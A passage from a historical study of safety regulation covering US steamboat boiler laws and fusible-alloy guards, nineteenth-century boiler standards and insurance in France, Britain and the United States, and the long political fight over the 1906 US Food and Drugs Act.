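The part of the Act that relied most on scientists failed. Owners had to fix the fusible alloy to their boilers "in a suitable manner", but the law did not say what that meant. At their first meeting the supervisors left the choice to the local boards. Many boats carried the metal in open tubes, where steam pressure spoiled it, a problem the Franklin Institute had found in the 1830s.

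Cadwallader Evans's safety guard kept the steam away from its alloy. While solid, the alloy held a spindle still. When the flue overheated, the alloy softened, the spindle turned, and the device sounded an alarm or let off steam. About 135 boats had the guard when Congress passed the Act.

William Gouge, an economic historian who joined the Treasury in 1854, read Evans's pamphlet and decided that the guard was the only device that met the law. In April 1854 he and Treasury Secretary James Guthrie, who was not related to Alfred, persuaded the supervisors to meet in Washington, where they adopted a rule requiring inspectors to reject any method that exposed the alloy to steam pressure. John Lawrence Smith, a chemistry professor and the secretary's son-in-law, drafted the rule. It did not name Evans, but everyone had his patented device in mind. Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats, about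 half of the western fleet, had guards by 1856.

Engineers called the guards "humbug" for several reasons, some of them selfish. A device that worked without the engineer made his skill less valuable and implied that he could not be trusted, and requiring the patented device would have given Evans a monopoly. Owners disliked the cost. But the engineers also thought that the alloy did not work, and the Treasury's chemists were finding the same.

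Evans would not reveal his recipe, and he wanted $1,500 a year to make the alloy for the government. The Navy Yard tried to make its own, but the melting point could be off by the equivalent of 40 pounds of pressure. The Treasury then turned to James Booth, a chemist at the U.S. Mint in Philadelphia. Booth found that a mixture of seven parts tin to four parts lead melted reliably, but it worked only for pressures up to about 130 pounds. The mixtures for higher pressures softened gradually over as much as 65 degrees Fahrenheit, equivalent to about 100 pounds of steam pressure. He wrote that such an alloy would be "absolutely valueless". In September 1854, with Evans dead or dying, Gouge proposed in a letter marked "PRIVATE" that Crawford quietly obtain some of Evans's alloy for Booth to analyse.

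That autumn two engineers' associations sent in reports on the alloy. The Wheeling association called it "a perfect FAILURE and an imposition on Steam Boat money". The St. Louis association, which represented 280 engineers, argued more carefully. Its members said they had accepted the new law's examinations and penalties and would welcome any device that made their work less dangerous. But they argued that chemists disagreed about the melting points of alloys, that impurities changed those points, and that an alloy might not melt at the same temperature twice. They used Booth's own words about the uncertainty against him.

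The argument continued in 1856 between Gouge and James McCord, a local inspector at St. Louis. McCord had evidence from some eighty boats that the alloy melted at pressures 10 to 30 pounds away from the figure stamped on it. Gouge replied that McCord had misunderstood the device, which measured heat and ought to melt at a lower pressure when the flues were bare. He quoted Captain Thomas Haldeman, who had seen a guard go off at 150 pounds with plenty of water in the boiler and at 50 pounds when the water had sunk below the flues.

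Gouge was right about the principle. But when water covers the flues, its temperature rises and falls with the pressure, so an alloy that is off by 30 pounds in a well-filled boiler is inaccurate. In tests aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* that year, the alloys for 140 and 150 pounds melted at least 10 degrees too high. Booth came to doubt that Evans had ever made a reliable high-pressure alloy, but he still thought the guards were worth keeping as an extra precaution.

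The local boards soon stopped ordering alloy, and some engineers tied the guards down so they could not go off. In February 1859 the *Princess*, which had an Evans guard on every boiler, exploded in Louisiana and killed scores of people. Later that year an engineer swore that Charles Ross, who had replaced Embree at St. Louis, had told him to fill a troublesome guard with lead. Ross denied this but said that the guards were useless and that the supervisors would probably abolish them. Treasury Secretary Howell Cobb wrote to the other supervisors that there would be "anarchy instead of regular government" if officers enforced only the laws they found expedient. They assured him they would uphold the law, and several added that the alloy did not work. By the early 1860s the guards had gone out of use.

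Nobody knows whether the guards saved lives. Explosions were rarest in 1856 and 1857, when the guards were most common, but the totals of three and four are too small to prove anything. The large drop had come in 1853, before the Treasury began to promote the guards.

Inspectors and trained engineers liked the hydrostatic test, which the Franklin Institute had also recommended, because it caught bad boilers. They accepted scientific advice that they could check for themselves, but rejected the alloy device because its results kept contradicting the claims made for it. The Treasury treated their doubts as ignorance and then as disobedience, although its own chemist shared many of them. Congress had passed the alloy clause before anyone settled whether a suitable alloy existed, and the men who had to use the metal on the rivers could not ignore that question.

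### The *Sultana* and the Act of 1871

In April 1865, as the Civil War was ending, the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed about 1,500 people, more than twice as many as died in all the explosions on the western rivers from 1853 to 1860. According to Bernhardt, the boat was meant to carry at most 376 passengers, but her captain had taken on some 2,000 freed Union prisoners of war. One of her boilers was in poor repair and gave way under the strain.

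The disaster showed a failure to enforce the rules rather than a gap in them. Inspectors had been setting passenger limits since the first months of the Act, but the captain ignored his limit and nobody stopped him. The disaster also shows how much a death rate can depend on one boat. The study by Langlois and colleagues ends in 1860. If it ran to 1865, the Act would look far less successful at preventing deaths, though hardly less successful at preventing explosions.

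The supervisors had been asking Congress for a stronger law since 1853. They wanted it to cover the freight boats, ferries and tugs that the 1852 Act had exempted, which they suspected of causing collisions with passenger steamers. Some owners of exempt boats had asked for inspections, and insurers preferred boats that had passed. The House approved some of the proposals in 1860, but the Senate did not take them up.

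Congress finally rewrote the law in February 1871. *An Act to provide for the better Security of Life* applied to vessels "propelled in whole or in part by steam", whether or not they carried passengers. It required captains and chief mates to hold licences, as engineers and pilots already did. Boilers had to have a gauge, locked away from the crew, that recorded the highest pressure reached and every time the pressure rose above the limit. Such a record would have made it much harder to run a boat at 150 pounds on a certificate for 110.

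The law also moved power to Washington. Ten supervising inspectors, one of them for the Pacific coast, and a supervising inspector-general now met there every January as a board. Their rules had the force of law once the Treasury secretary approved them. Under the 1852 Act, Gouge and Cobb could only press the supervisors to adopt the guard and scold them when they resisted. From 1871, no safety device could go on a boat without the approval of both the board and the secretary.

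The U.S. Congress still required fusible metal, but for the simpler purpose of melting when the water fell too low. Bernhardt notes that a plug of pure tin was now enough. Tin melts at a single temperature, about 450 degrees Fahrenheit, while steam at 110 pounds is about 345 degrees. A tin plug would therefore stay solid while water covered it and melt when the fire overheated the bare iron, without anyone having to mix an alloy.

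## Steam boilers on land in France, Britain and the United States

The American steamboat laws applied only to vessels, and no federal law covered factory boilers, which could burst in the same way. France and Britain had similar boilers on land, and the three countries treated them so differently that comparing them helps to show what public agreement contributes to safety. The historian Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, writes that France set standards in 1823, before a steam boiler had caused any accident there. Britain's Parliament held five inquiries between 1817 and 1870 but set no rules for industrial boilers until 1902. In the United States, insurers and engineers took the lead, and Massachusetts passed a law after a 1905 disaster.

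### A quarrel in Paris

High-pressure boilers reached France in 1815. The Paris newspapers reported explosions in Britain and the United States, and in March 1822 the interior minister, Corbière, banned such boilers within 70 metres of any home, which in effect banned them from cities. *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* (Fressoz, 2014) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Paris health council, which usually sided with manufacturers, refused to apply the ban. It argued that anyone could turn a low-pressure boiler into a high-pressure one by overloading the safety valve, so the minister's reasoning could be used against every steam engine. High-pressure engines also got two or three times as much work out of the coal. The council was willing to accept an owner's promise to stay below two atmospheres (one atmosphere is normal air pressure, about 14.7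 pounds per square inch), but the prefect of police refused, replying that safety had to come from the construction of the machine.

Parisians were also fighting over gas lighting. The engineer Antoine Pauwels had built a gasometer, a tank for storing gas, near the fashionable boulevards, ten times the size of the largest in London. His shareholders included prominent liberals, and a liberal government had approved the project before the ultraroyalists, the most conservative supporters of the monarchy, took power. Wealthy neighbours, led by Baron Walckenaer, campaigned against it. Walckenaer conceded that an explosion was improbable but argued that it would be so terrible that nobody should accept any uncertainty. In September 1823 the Conseil d'État, which ruled on disputes with the administration, cancelled the permit. The liberal press called this a scandal, and one newspaper editor was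 sentenced to three months in prison for an article about it.

The government referred both quarrels to the Academy of Sciences, the country's leading scientific body. The Academy was less neutral than it looked. Two members of its panel on gas, Gay-Lussac and Darcet, had helped design a gas plant, and the panel took several of its precautions from Pauwels's tank. Officials then struck out the rules that would have needed constant supervision and kept those that an inspector could check in one visit. The ordinance of 1824 set no limit on the size of gasometers, so Pauwels kept his, and others could build equally large ones in any French city.

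The two sides never agreed on how dangerous steam or gas was. Manufacturers gained a legal right to stay in the city, and their neighbours gained some protection. The king issued the rules as ordinances, so the government did not need the legislature's approval.

### A formula for boilers

Five academicians, including the physicist Ampère and the mathematician Laplace, proposed boiler safety devices that workers could not tamper with. The French ordinance of 29 October 1823, reproduced in Annales des Mines' *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression*, required them on every boiler working above two atmospheres. Each boiler needed two safety valves, one under a locked grille whose key stayed with the head of the business, and two plates of fusible alloy, set to melt at 10 and 20 degrees Celsius above the boiler's normal temperature. Makers had to test each boiler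 at five times its working pressure. The boiler had to stand in a room at least 27 times its own volume, behind a wall a metre thick, with no home or workshop overhead. Government mining engineers had to visit once a year.

To set the melting points, the Academy needed to know how hot steam is at each pressure. Its physicists ran a glass tube twenty metres up a school tower in Paris and took measurements up to 24 atmospheres.

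In 1828 the mining administration also fixed the thickness of the iron. Its instruction, which the minister approved on 12 July and which appears in the Annales des Mines, gives this formula:

t = 0.018 × d × (n − 1) + 3

Here t is the minimum thickness in millimetres, d is the boiler's diameter in centimetres, and n is its working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts one from n because the air outside pushes back with one atmosphere. The extra 3 millimetres made up for wear, heat and the bending of the plates. A boiler one metre across, working at five atmospheres, therefore needed

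t = 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres.

The American steamboat rule of 1852 would have allowed plates about 3.2 millimetres thick for the same boiler. The French instruction also set a maximum thickness of 14 millimetres, because very thick plates deteriorated in the fire. A boiler working at eight atmospheres could therefore be no wider than about 87 centimetres.

Fressoz believes this was the first equation to define the legal form of a technical object. He puts the safety factor at ten, meaning that boilers were designed for ten times their working pressure. Boiler makers complained about the wasted metal. But the administration had few engineers, and they inspected only the outside of a boiler. Thick iron would still be strong after years of unmeasured rust.

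### What the mining engineers could enforce

Many owners ignored the rules. In 1827 the mining engineer for the Haut-Rhin, in eastern France, reported that only four of the twenty boilers in his district had fusible plates. The Industrial Society of Mulhouse, in the same district, refused to apply the 1828 rules strictly. It argued that locking up a safety valve was dangerous because nobody could check whether it had stuck. Because so many owners broke the rules, judges were reluctant to convict anyone for a violation alone.

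The French engineers also had a reason to blame someone else after an explosion, because reporting that a boiler was in bad condition meant admitting that they had failed to notice it. Fressoz found that they attributed about a third of explosions to workers' mistakes, while British inspectors at mid-century blamed workers for only one in ten.

The formula does not seem to have held back French industry much. At an 1860 inquiry, French boiler makers worried that their British rivals could undercut them by 30 to 40 percent, but they blamed the price of raw materials and the size of British workshops. The rule may have encouraged a better design. The required thickness rose with diameter, so a boiler that heated its water inside narrow tubes needed much less iron. After 1850 the engineer Julien Belleville developed boilers of this kind and advertised them as explosion-proof, and the Royal Navy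 later bought them.

Industrialists nevertheless pressed for change, and in January 1865 a decree abolished both the thickness rule and the yearly visits. That year, the Mulhouse society founded an association of steam users modelled on one in Manchester. An 1880 decree again required yearly inspections of boilers, inside and out, but did not specify who should do them. By the early twentieth century, steam users' associations inspected about 30 percent of France's 100,000 boilers.

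### Why Britain set no standard

Britain had far more boilers and explosions. Its first safety law for factories, in 1844, dealt mainly with fencing off machinery in textile mills. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* gives official figures showing that explosions rose from 104 in the 1840s to 483 in the 1860s, and deaths from 209 to 710, though better records account for part of the increase. A boiler at a bobbin factory burst beside a school playground and killed eight children. A factory inspector knew of a twelve-year-old boy who had sole charge of boilers under four storeys of workers.

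From 1863 to 1868, boiler explosions killed 390 people, while railway accidents killed 244 passengers. Parliament had already regulated boilers on trains and passenger steamships. The victims of factory boilers were mostly working-class, but that cannot fully explain why Parliament had not regulated those boilers too, because it had passed safety laws for mines and textile mills.

A standard was harder to introduce in Britain than in France. British manufacturers already had thousands of boilers when Parliament first considered the problem in 1817, while France had only about two hundred steam engines at the start of the 1820s. Forcing all the existing British boilers to meet a new standard would have been impractical, and exempting them would have given their owners an unfair advantage. British owners also argued that any fixed design would soon be out of date, and that an owner who held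 an official certificate would stop taking care.

Bartrip's main explanation is that no important group consistently wanted a law. Explosions happened in every industry, so no single trade union treated them as its own issue, and the unions took up the question only in the mid-1870s. On the American rivers, by contrast, engineers, many owners and the travelling public had wanted something from a steamboat law. British officials were no keener on a boiler law. In the 1860s the Home Office and the Board of Trade each tried to hand the problem to the other, and the Board described it as "rather one of police than of trade regulation".

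In 1869 two Liberals and a Conservative introduced a bill for government inspection of boilers. Directors of a boiler insurance company came to London to lobby MPs, and the sponsors withdrew the bill without a debate. A select committee studied the question in 1870 and 1871. At most nine of its nineteen members represented Lancashire seats, four members were cotton spinners, and the chairman, John Hick, was on the committee of the Manchester association that sold private inspections. No trade union official gave evidence.

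The witnesses agreed that most explosions came from bad construction and misuse, but they proposed five different remedies. In Congress, by contrast, members who disagreed about why boilers burst had voted for the same inspections. The select committee rejected compulsory inspection. It recommended that the owner of a burst boiler have to prove he was not at fault, much as Congress had required of steamboat owners in 1838. Two bills to enact its proposals lapsed for lack of time.

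### Inspection sold with insurance

The Manchester association was the work of Sir William Fairbairn, a well-known engineer. In January 1855, 271 steam users formally set up what became the Manchester Steam Users' Association. Members paid £2 to join and 30 shillings a year per boiler, and the association's inspectors examined the boilers and gave advice. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection".

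He refused to offer insurance because he thought that an owner who could claim for an explosion would take less care to prevent one, a problem economists now call *moral hazard*. But some owners doubted the value of inspections by an association that lost no money if an inspected boiler burst. In 1859 the association's chief engineer left to help found a company that insured boilers as well as inspecting them. In 1864 the association gave in and began to guarantee the boilers it inspected. By 1865 the company covered more than 10,000 boilers, while the association had fewer than 2,000.

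The new company charged a pound a year per boiler, 17 shillings for inspection and only 3 for insurance. Its inspectors came five times a year and went inside the boiler once a year. They recorded how far rust had spread and proposed repairs. French mining engineers came once a year and mostly checked that the required devices were in place. The insurers based premiums on the boiler's size and especially its age, because they blamed most explosions on wear. This partly answered Fairbairn's objection that an insured owner might take less care, since the insurer now had a reason to watch him.

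In the 1860s, France and Britain each had about six explosions a year for every 10,000 boilers, while inspected British boilers had about two. Fressoz concludes that the insurers brought the national rate down as their business grew, and estimates that they covered half of Britain's boilers by the 1880s. Bartrip concludes that private inspection never controlled explosions, because it was voluntary and in 1870 reached fewer than 20,000 boilers, less than a fifth of the total.

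If the inspected fifth of boilers exploded at a rate of two per 10,000 and the average was six, as their figures suggest, the uninspected boilers exploded at a rate of about seven. Had each group kept its own rate while inspection spread to half of all boilers, the national rate would have fallen to about 4.5. The insurers could have caused at most this drop of about 1.5. A witness told the select committee that the firms paying for inspection were careful ones that kept their boilers in good order anyway. Buying a policy would not have made such firms much safer. Boilers were also improving, because makers began to use mild steel in 1865 and adopted machine riveting in the 1870s.

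### The Acts of 1882 and 1890

Until 1882 the only official inquiry into an explosion was a coroner's inquest, held only if someone had died. Jurors who knew nothing about boilers usually returned a verdict of accidental death. In 1869 a jury in Oxford asked for a scientific investigation, and the coroner replied that he had no power to pay for one.

Explosions were frequent around 1880, and one at Batley in Yorkshire killed sixteen people. Hugh Mason, a cotton-mill owner who had succeeded Fairbairn as president of the Manchester association, introduced a bill, and two trade unionists in Parliament, Thomas Burt and Henry Broadhurst, supported it. The Boiler Explosions Act of 1882 required owners to notify the Board of Trade of every explosion and let the Board investigate. It did not provide for inspecting boilers or licensing the people who tended them.

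Mason's association had long preferred inquiries to compulsory inspection. The unions had wanted licences since 1875, but an amendment to add them to the bill failed. The unions accepted the bill because the Employers' Liability Act of 1880 had made it easier for injured workers to claim compensation, and an official finding of neglect would support their claims. Employers and unions could therefore support the same law for opposite reasons, but only because it required so little of boiler owners.

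The 1882 Act left out domestic boilers and those in mines, in government service and on certified steamships. An Act of 1890 brought most of these under the same system of inquiries. The Board published its findings from 1884, but its reports mostly described individual accidents and offered few general lessons.

### The Hartford company and the 1914 code

In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company combined inspection with insurance, as the British companies did. Fressoz dates its founding to 1867, while Budimir (2025), in *Steam boiler safety and the deadliest maritime disaster in U.S. history*, places it a year after the *Sultana* explosion of 1865. Budimir describes the company's inspectors as setting high standards for building boilers, but Fressoz writes that it failed to attract enough customers to reduce the risk as insurers had in Europe. Both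 assessments may be right, since a company can set high standards without having many customers.

Congress did not regulate boilers on land, which left the matter to the states. It had regulated steamboats under its power over commerce between the states, and a boiler that never left its mill would have been much harder to bring under that power.

In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Public outcry led to boiler rules that became state law in 1908. Manufacturers objected that government should not interfere in a private matter, and some opposed any limit on steam pressure. American steamboat owners had made similar arguments more than half a century earlier.

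The American Society of Mechanical Engineers, founded in 1880, published a code for testing boilers in 1884. In 1914 it published the first edition of its Boiler Code, which covered how to build them. As a professional society, it could not compel anyone to follow the code, so owners had to follow it only where a state adopted it or an insurer or customer insisted on it. The engineers could agree on the code without waiting for Congress or every state legislature.

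### Explosions in four countries

Fressoz compares explosion rates for 1882 to 1892, including those for Germany. The last column here divides deaths by explosions.

| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per 10,000 boilers | Deaths per explosion |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

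The British row is the least reliable, because nobody had counted the country's boilers. Insurers' estimates for the 1880s range from about 100,000 to 120,000. The table's 0.5 deaths per explosion is also hard to reconcile with Bartrip's yearly totals for 1882 to 1885, which add up to 156 explosions and 125 deaths, or 0.8 deaths per explosion. British owners had to report explosions that killed nobody, which raises the number of explosions and lowers the average deaths per explosion.

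American owners had no national duty to report explosions, so minor ones were probably more likely to go unrecorded. That would help explain why recorded American explosions look so deadly, and it would mean that the true American rate was higher than 20. Fressoz also writes that as many boilers exploded in the United States in a month as in Germany in a year, with about the same number of boilers. That implies twelve times the German rate, compared with about nine times in the table. Even so, the United States would have needed four times as many boilers as the table assumes to match the British or French rate.

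France abolished its formula in 1865, so the table is a poor test of it. The figures for the 1860s are a better guide, because most French boilers then in use dated from before the change. In that decade France had about the same explosion rate as Britain, although France had had standards for four decades and Britain had none. The French rate might still have been higher without thick iron, because French owners often broke the other rules and the mining engineers rarely saw inside a boiler.

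### The boilers that insurers missed

A boiler insurance policy needed only an owner and an insurer to agree. They did not have to read the same newspaper, support the same party, or wait for Parliament to decide whether the state should enter private factories. Through these policies, insurers inspected thousands of British boilers more closely than the French state inspected boilers in France, during decades when Parliament could not pass even a weak law.

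But insurers had no power to shut a boiler down. The chairman of the National Boiler Insurance Company told the select committee that his firm could only refuse to renew a policy. He knew of defective boilers that had stayed in use after his company stopped insuring them, sometimes with disastrous results. Many owners were reluctant to stop production for an internal examination. Some insured their boilers for as little as £100 just to get cheap inspections, and with so little money at stake, the insurer sometimes did not bother to inspect.

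The policies also did little for the people most likely to die. Injured workers rarely won claims against employers before 1880, and an engineer told the committee in 1871 that he knew of no bereaved family that had sued a steam user. A boiler maker told the same committee that "nobody seems to suffer very much except those who are hurt by the explosion". Owners who did not expect to pay for deaths had less reason to buy insurance or pay for repairs.

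About half of British boilers were still uninsured in the 1880s, and Fressoz judges them more dangerous than the average French boiler. In the United States, many of the worst boilers were in sawmills scattered through the forests, with cheap machinery and little supervision. In France, the portable engines that threshed grain in the fields were less safe than factory boilers. An inspector could visit a Manchester mill far more easily than a remote sawmill. Insurers also charged more for older boilers.

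During the 1880s, British trade unions backed several bills that could have reached these owners by making inspection, insurance or the licensing of boiler attendants compulsory. The bills all failed, largely because the private inspection and insurance bodies opposed them.

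## The long delay of American food and drug law, 1879–1906

British boiler bills failed largely because no powerful group wanted them. American food and drug bills had many supporters but still took 27 years to become a general law. In 1905 a magazine revealed that medicine makers had been using newspapers to defeat state laws. So the American case shows how far the press can block regulation and what other obstacles there are.

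### A hundred and ninety measures

Between January 1879 and June 1906, members of Congress introduced 190 measures to protect buyers of food and drugs, according to a count by the historian Thomas Bailey. In *The Struggle for Federal Food and Drugs Legislation*, Reier describes what happened to each group of measures.

| Outcome | Measures |
|---|---|
| Nothing after introduction | 141 |
| Favourable committee report only | 23 |
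| Unfavourable committee report | 9 |
| Passed the House only | 6 |
| Passed the Senate only | 3 |
| Became law | 8 |

Other counts are lower. The Library of Congress (2024) gives more than 100 bills from 1880 on, while EBSCO's encyclopedia article *Pure Food and Drug Act and Meat Inspection Act* gives about 160. The counts may differ because some include bills on single products, such as lard. EBSCO describes the eight bills that passed as limited laws, mostly about imports and exports. Bailey found that Congress readily controlled imported food, was slower to control exports, and found it hardest to ban adulterated food in interstate trade. *Adulterated* food was food that a maker had cheapened with something else, such as jam made from apple scraps and dye.

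### Butter, lard, baking powder and whiskey

Margarine reached American shops in the early 1870s and sold well to working-class families because it cost much less than butter. Dairy farmers called it a "greasy counterfeit" and asked for laws against it. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) describes the federal tax that resulted in 1886. Makers paid two cents a pound and $600 a year, wholesalers paid $480 a year and retailers paid $48 a year. For a grocer who sold 100 pounds a month, the retail fee came to four cents a pound, on top of the maker's two cents. Almost all Southern members of Congress opposed the tax because margarine contained cottonseed oil, a Southern product.

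Cottonseed oil also went into cheap lard, so the next fight set cotton states against hog-raising states. In 1892 Senator Paddock of Nebraska got a general pure food bill through the Senate with the hog producers' support, but cottonseed producers stopped it in the House. Baking powder makers who used cream of tartar and those who used cheaper alum each told Congress that the other group's powder was unhealthy. By 1900, according to a historian whom Law and Libecap quote, any wording would have met opposition from one side or the other.

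The longest quarrel was over whiskey. Distillers in Kentucky, Maryland, Virginia and Pennsylvania sold "straight" whiskey, while firms in Illinois, Indiana and Ohio sold cheaper "blended" whiskey. The pure food bills would have required blenders to list their ingredients on the label, and the blenders said this would expose their trade secrets. Senator McCumber of North Dakota, one of the bill's managers, said in 1906 that the blenders had boasted of stopping the legislation single-handed in the previous two Congresses.

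All these trades could support pure food in principle, but a law had to define it, and any definition helped one seller against another. Any definition of whiskey favoured either distillers or blenders, whereas the boiler test had favoured no theory of explosions. Young, in *The Long Struggle for the Law*, notes that the bills covered food, drink and drugs together, so they affected businesses in every congressional district.

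### States' rights and the unbroken package

Southern Democrats objected on constitutional grounds. They denied that Congress could use the *police power*, a state's general authority over the health, welfare and morals of its people. A Georgia congressman said the federal government "was not created for the purpose of cutting your toe nails or corns".

Nearly all states had pure food laws by 1906, but only about half had assigned an agency to enforce them. States also could not stop goods that arrived from elsewhere in an "original and unbroken package". Senator Heyburn of Idaho told the Senate that some factories made products that their own state banned and shipped all of them to other states. Louisiana's steamboat law had failed for a similar reason.

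By the 1900s, few members of Congress openly opposed pure food laws. Bills were instead held up behind appropriations, or by members who agreed with the aim but disliked the drafting. Reier writes that when one house passed a bill, the other seemed to have an understanding that it would block the bill. Early in 1903 the Senate voted 32 to 28 against taking up a bill that the House had passed.

### The red clause

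In the age of the party press, editors had kept quiet to protect their parties. By 1900 many papers were independent of the parties but depended on advertisers, and makers of *patent medicines* were among the largest advertisers. These medicines were brand-name remedies sold to the public, usually with secret recipes and seldom with an actual patent.

Nobody knew exactly how much the medicine makers spent on advertising. Frank Cheney, who made Hall's Catarrh Cure in Toledo, Ohio, put the larger firms' spending at $20 million a year around 1899, or more than $1,000 for each periodical in the country. The journalist Mark Sullivan put the figure at $40 million in 1905. Harvey Wiley, the government's chief food chemist, said $100 million, which is hard to believe, since the public spent only about $75 million to $100 million a year on the medicines.

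Cheney found a way to use this money against legislation. *The Great American Fraud* (1905), Samuel Hopkins Adams's series for *Collier's* magazine, described the "red clause", which Cheney printed in red ink across his advertising contracts. It voided the contract "should your state, or the United States Government, pass any law" that restricted the sale of such medicines. Cheney told the Proprietary Association, the medicine makers' trade body, that he had signed contracts with 15,000 to 16,000 newspapers, and that the only editor who balked had later signed.

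He also told them that when Illinois wanted to charge him $300, he wrote to about forty papers and asked them to look at their contracts. Every one of them ran an article the next week, he said, and the proposal failed. Other large firms copied the clause. The association kept an agent in each state capital to telegraph the text of any hostile bill to its headquarters. Headquarters sent copies to the members, and each member then wired the newspapers it paid.

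A second clause in some contracts let the advertiser cancel over what the paper printed. The clause used by the J. C. Ayer Company, which sold sarsaparilla, covered anything "detrimental" to its interests, in the news columns or elsewhere. After the *Cleveland Press* attacked the drug trade, six manufacturers cancelled advertising within 48 hours, and the paper lost more than $18,000.

In February 1905 Cheney wrote to newspapers across Massachusetts that if any of five bills passed he would have to stop advertising in the state, and "respectfully" referred the papers to their contracts. At least one paper sent every legislator a marked copy of its editorial against the main bill. In March the lower house spent a whole afternoon debating a bill to require a list of contents on every bottle. Sullivan (1905), in *The Patent Medicine Conspiracy Against Freedom of the Press*, counted some twenty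 speakers and thought the debate dramatic enough for large headlines, but the Massachusetts papers did not report it, and the bills failed.

Cheney denied that he had meant to control anybody. In a letter to a Kansas editor, William Allen White, he wrote that he advertised in more than 500 Kansas papers for about $8,000 a year on three-year contracts. If the state banned his medicine the day after he signed, he could owe $24,000 for useless advertising. This was a real risk, but it does not explain the letter to Massachusetts, where the main bill dealt with labels. His figures come to only about $16 a year for each paper, too little for one firm to frighten an editor, though dozens of firms with the same clause could.

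Adams and Sullivan wrote for a magazine that profited from scandal, but much of their evidence came from the association's own minutes and contracts, and Cheney did not deny that the clause existed. North Dakota's legislature passed a labelling law even though every paper there that carried Cheney's advertising had signed the clause. The *Evening Star* of Poughkeepsie, New York, refused to help the association.

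The clause can therefore explain why several state medicine laws failed, but it explains much less about Congress. Cheney devised it only "some years" before 1905, and cottonseed producers did not need it to stop the Paddock bill in 1892. The association's legislative chairman praised newspapers' pressure in Washington but did not say which bills the newspapers had stopped.

### Twelve men and a preservative

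Wiley became chief chemist of the Department of Agriculture in 1883. His bureau published long reports on what manufacturers put into food. In 1902 he began testing preservatives on a dozen young male volunteers, whom reporters called the "poison squad". The trials lasted five years.

The first preservatives tested were borax and boric acid, which packers used on meat. Wiley reported in *Effect of Preservatives* that small amounts taken for a long time reduced the men's appetite, caused a heavy feeling in the head or a lasting headache, and gradually lowered their weight. One to three grams a day soon caused distress and even nausea.

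Buyers could not know whether they were eating that much. Edwin Ladd, North Dakota's food commissioner, had found 20 to 45 grains (1.3 to 2.9 grams) of borax or boric acid in a pound of sausage or hamburger, about the dose that made Wiley's men ill. A quarter-pound helping contained only 0.3 to 0.7 grams, so for most people the question was what months of smaller doses would do.

Reier overstates the trials' results in saying they proved "conclusively" that preservatives were harmful. Only twelve people took part, and a volunteer who thinks he is eating poison may well get a headache for that reason alone. Physicians and scientists disagreed about borax when they testified to Congress, and Law and Libecap found little evidence that manufactured food was poisoning people on a large scale. Wiley also had more at stake than the professors who had tested boilers for the Franklin Institute, because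 his own bureau was going to enforce the law. But he could argue that labels should mention borax without proving that it was dangerous.

Newspapers around the world reported on the poison squad, another sign that the medicine makers' hold on the press did not extend to every subject.

### The coalition

Wiley spent years bringing together groups that wanted a law for different reasons. State chemists wanted it because they had no power over goods from other states. Ladd reported that he had never found a measurable amount of chicken in a can of potted chicken in North Dakota. In 1904 the General Federation of Women's Clubs set up a pure food committee, which sent about 2,000 letters and organised exhibits. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union objected to the alcohol in medicines. So did doctors, who also competed with the medicine makers for patients.

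Many manufacturers wanted a law too. A jam maker complained that he had to "manufacture differently for each state", and the director of a large Chicago wholesale firm said he needed a lawyer for every state. They wanted one national rule, and some hoped it would override stricter state laws, an effect lawyers call *preemption*. In 1906 Senator Money of Mississippi offered a substitute bill that the secretary of the National Food Manufacturers' Association had written. McCumber objected that the bill would interfere with state laws and left out patent medicines.

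From 1898 to 1900 Wiley's allies held three national congresses to agree on the text of a bill. Millers, brewers, beekeepers, druggists and temperance campaigners attended and settled many of their disagreements, but not those over butter, baking powder or whiskey.

### The magazines and the novel

Cheap printing, low postal rates and national advertising had created magazines that sold across the country for ten cents or less. Writers whom contemporaries called *muckrakers* used these magazines to expose corruption and fraud. Sullivan had written his article on the red clause for the *Ladies' Home Journal*. According to the Bibliotheca Alexandrina, the *Journal*'s publisher found it too long and legalistic and passed it to *Collier's*, which printed it in November 1905.

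Adams's series had begun there a month earlier. He compared the claims made for the medicines with what chemists found in them. Peruna, the best-known brand, was 28 percent alcohol, cost eight and a half cents to make and sold for a dollar. Liquozone, which its makers advertised for 37 diseases, was about 99 percent water. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* reprinted the articles, and Congress received a great many petitions.

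Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* came out as a book in February 1906. Sinclair, a socialist, wanted readers to care about immigrant workers in Chicago's meat-packing plants, but they noticed his few pages on rotten meat instead. Roosevelt sent two investigators to Chicago, and sales of meat fell by half. The large packers had fought government inspection but now saw that only inspectors could bring their customers back. They supported a separate Meat Inspection Act on favorable terms, with the Treasury paying the $3 million cost and no inspection date on cans.

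### The votes of 1906

Roosevelt asked Congress for a food and drug law in December 1905. Nelson Aldrich, the Republican leader in the Senate, asked whether Congress should now tell people what to eat and drink. McCumber answered that the bill would let people buy the food they actually wanted. Labeling did not stop anyone from buying blended whiskey or margarine.

| Date | Chamber | Question | Yes | No | Share in favour (%) |
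|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1903 | Senate | Take up the bill | 28 | 32 | 47 |
| 1903–1905 | House | Pass the bill | 201 | 68 | 75 |
| February 1906 | Senate | Pass the bill | 63 | 4 | 94 |
| June 1906 | House | Pass its own version | 241 | 17 | 93 |

The four senators who voted no came from Georgia, Texas, Louisiana and South Carolina, and all four gave constitutional reasons. Roosevelt signed the Food and Drugs Act on June 30, the same day he signed the meat law.

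The Act banned adulterated or misbranded food and drugs from interstate and foreign trade. Officials could seize the goods, and courts could fine or jail the sellers. A drug had to meet the standard in one of two professional handbooks or the one its maker stated on the label. Medicine labels had to give the amounts of alcohol and certain narcotics. The House had wanted the government to set standards for foods too, but House and Senate negotiators removed that clause. Congress had fought over definitions for 27 years, and leaving many of them out helped it pass the law.

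### What changed the Senate's mind

Popular accounts usually credit Sinclair. The FDA's *Part I*, a history by the agency that grew out of Wiley's bureau, calls the conditions he described "the final precipitating force" behind both laws. Young also thinks it took the meat scandal to get the law through.

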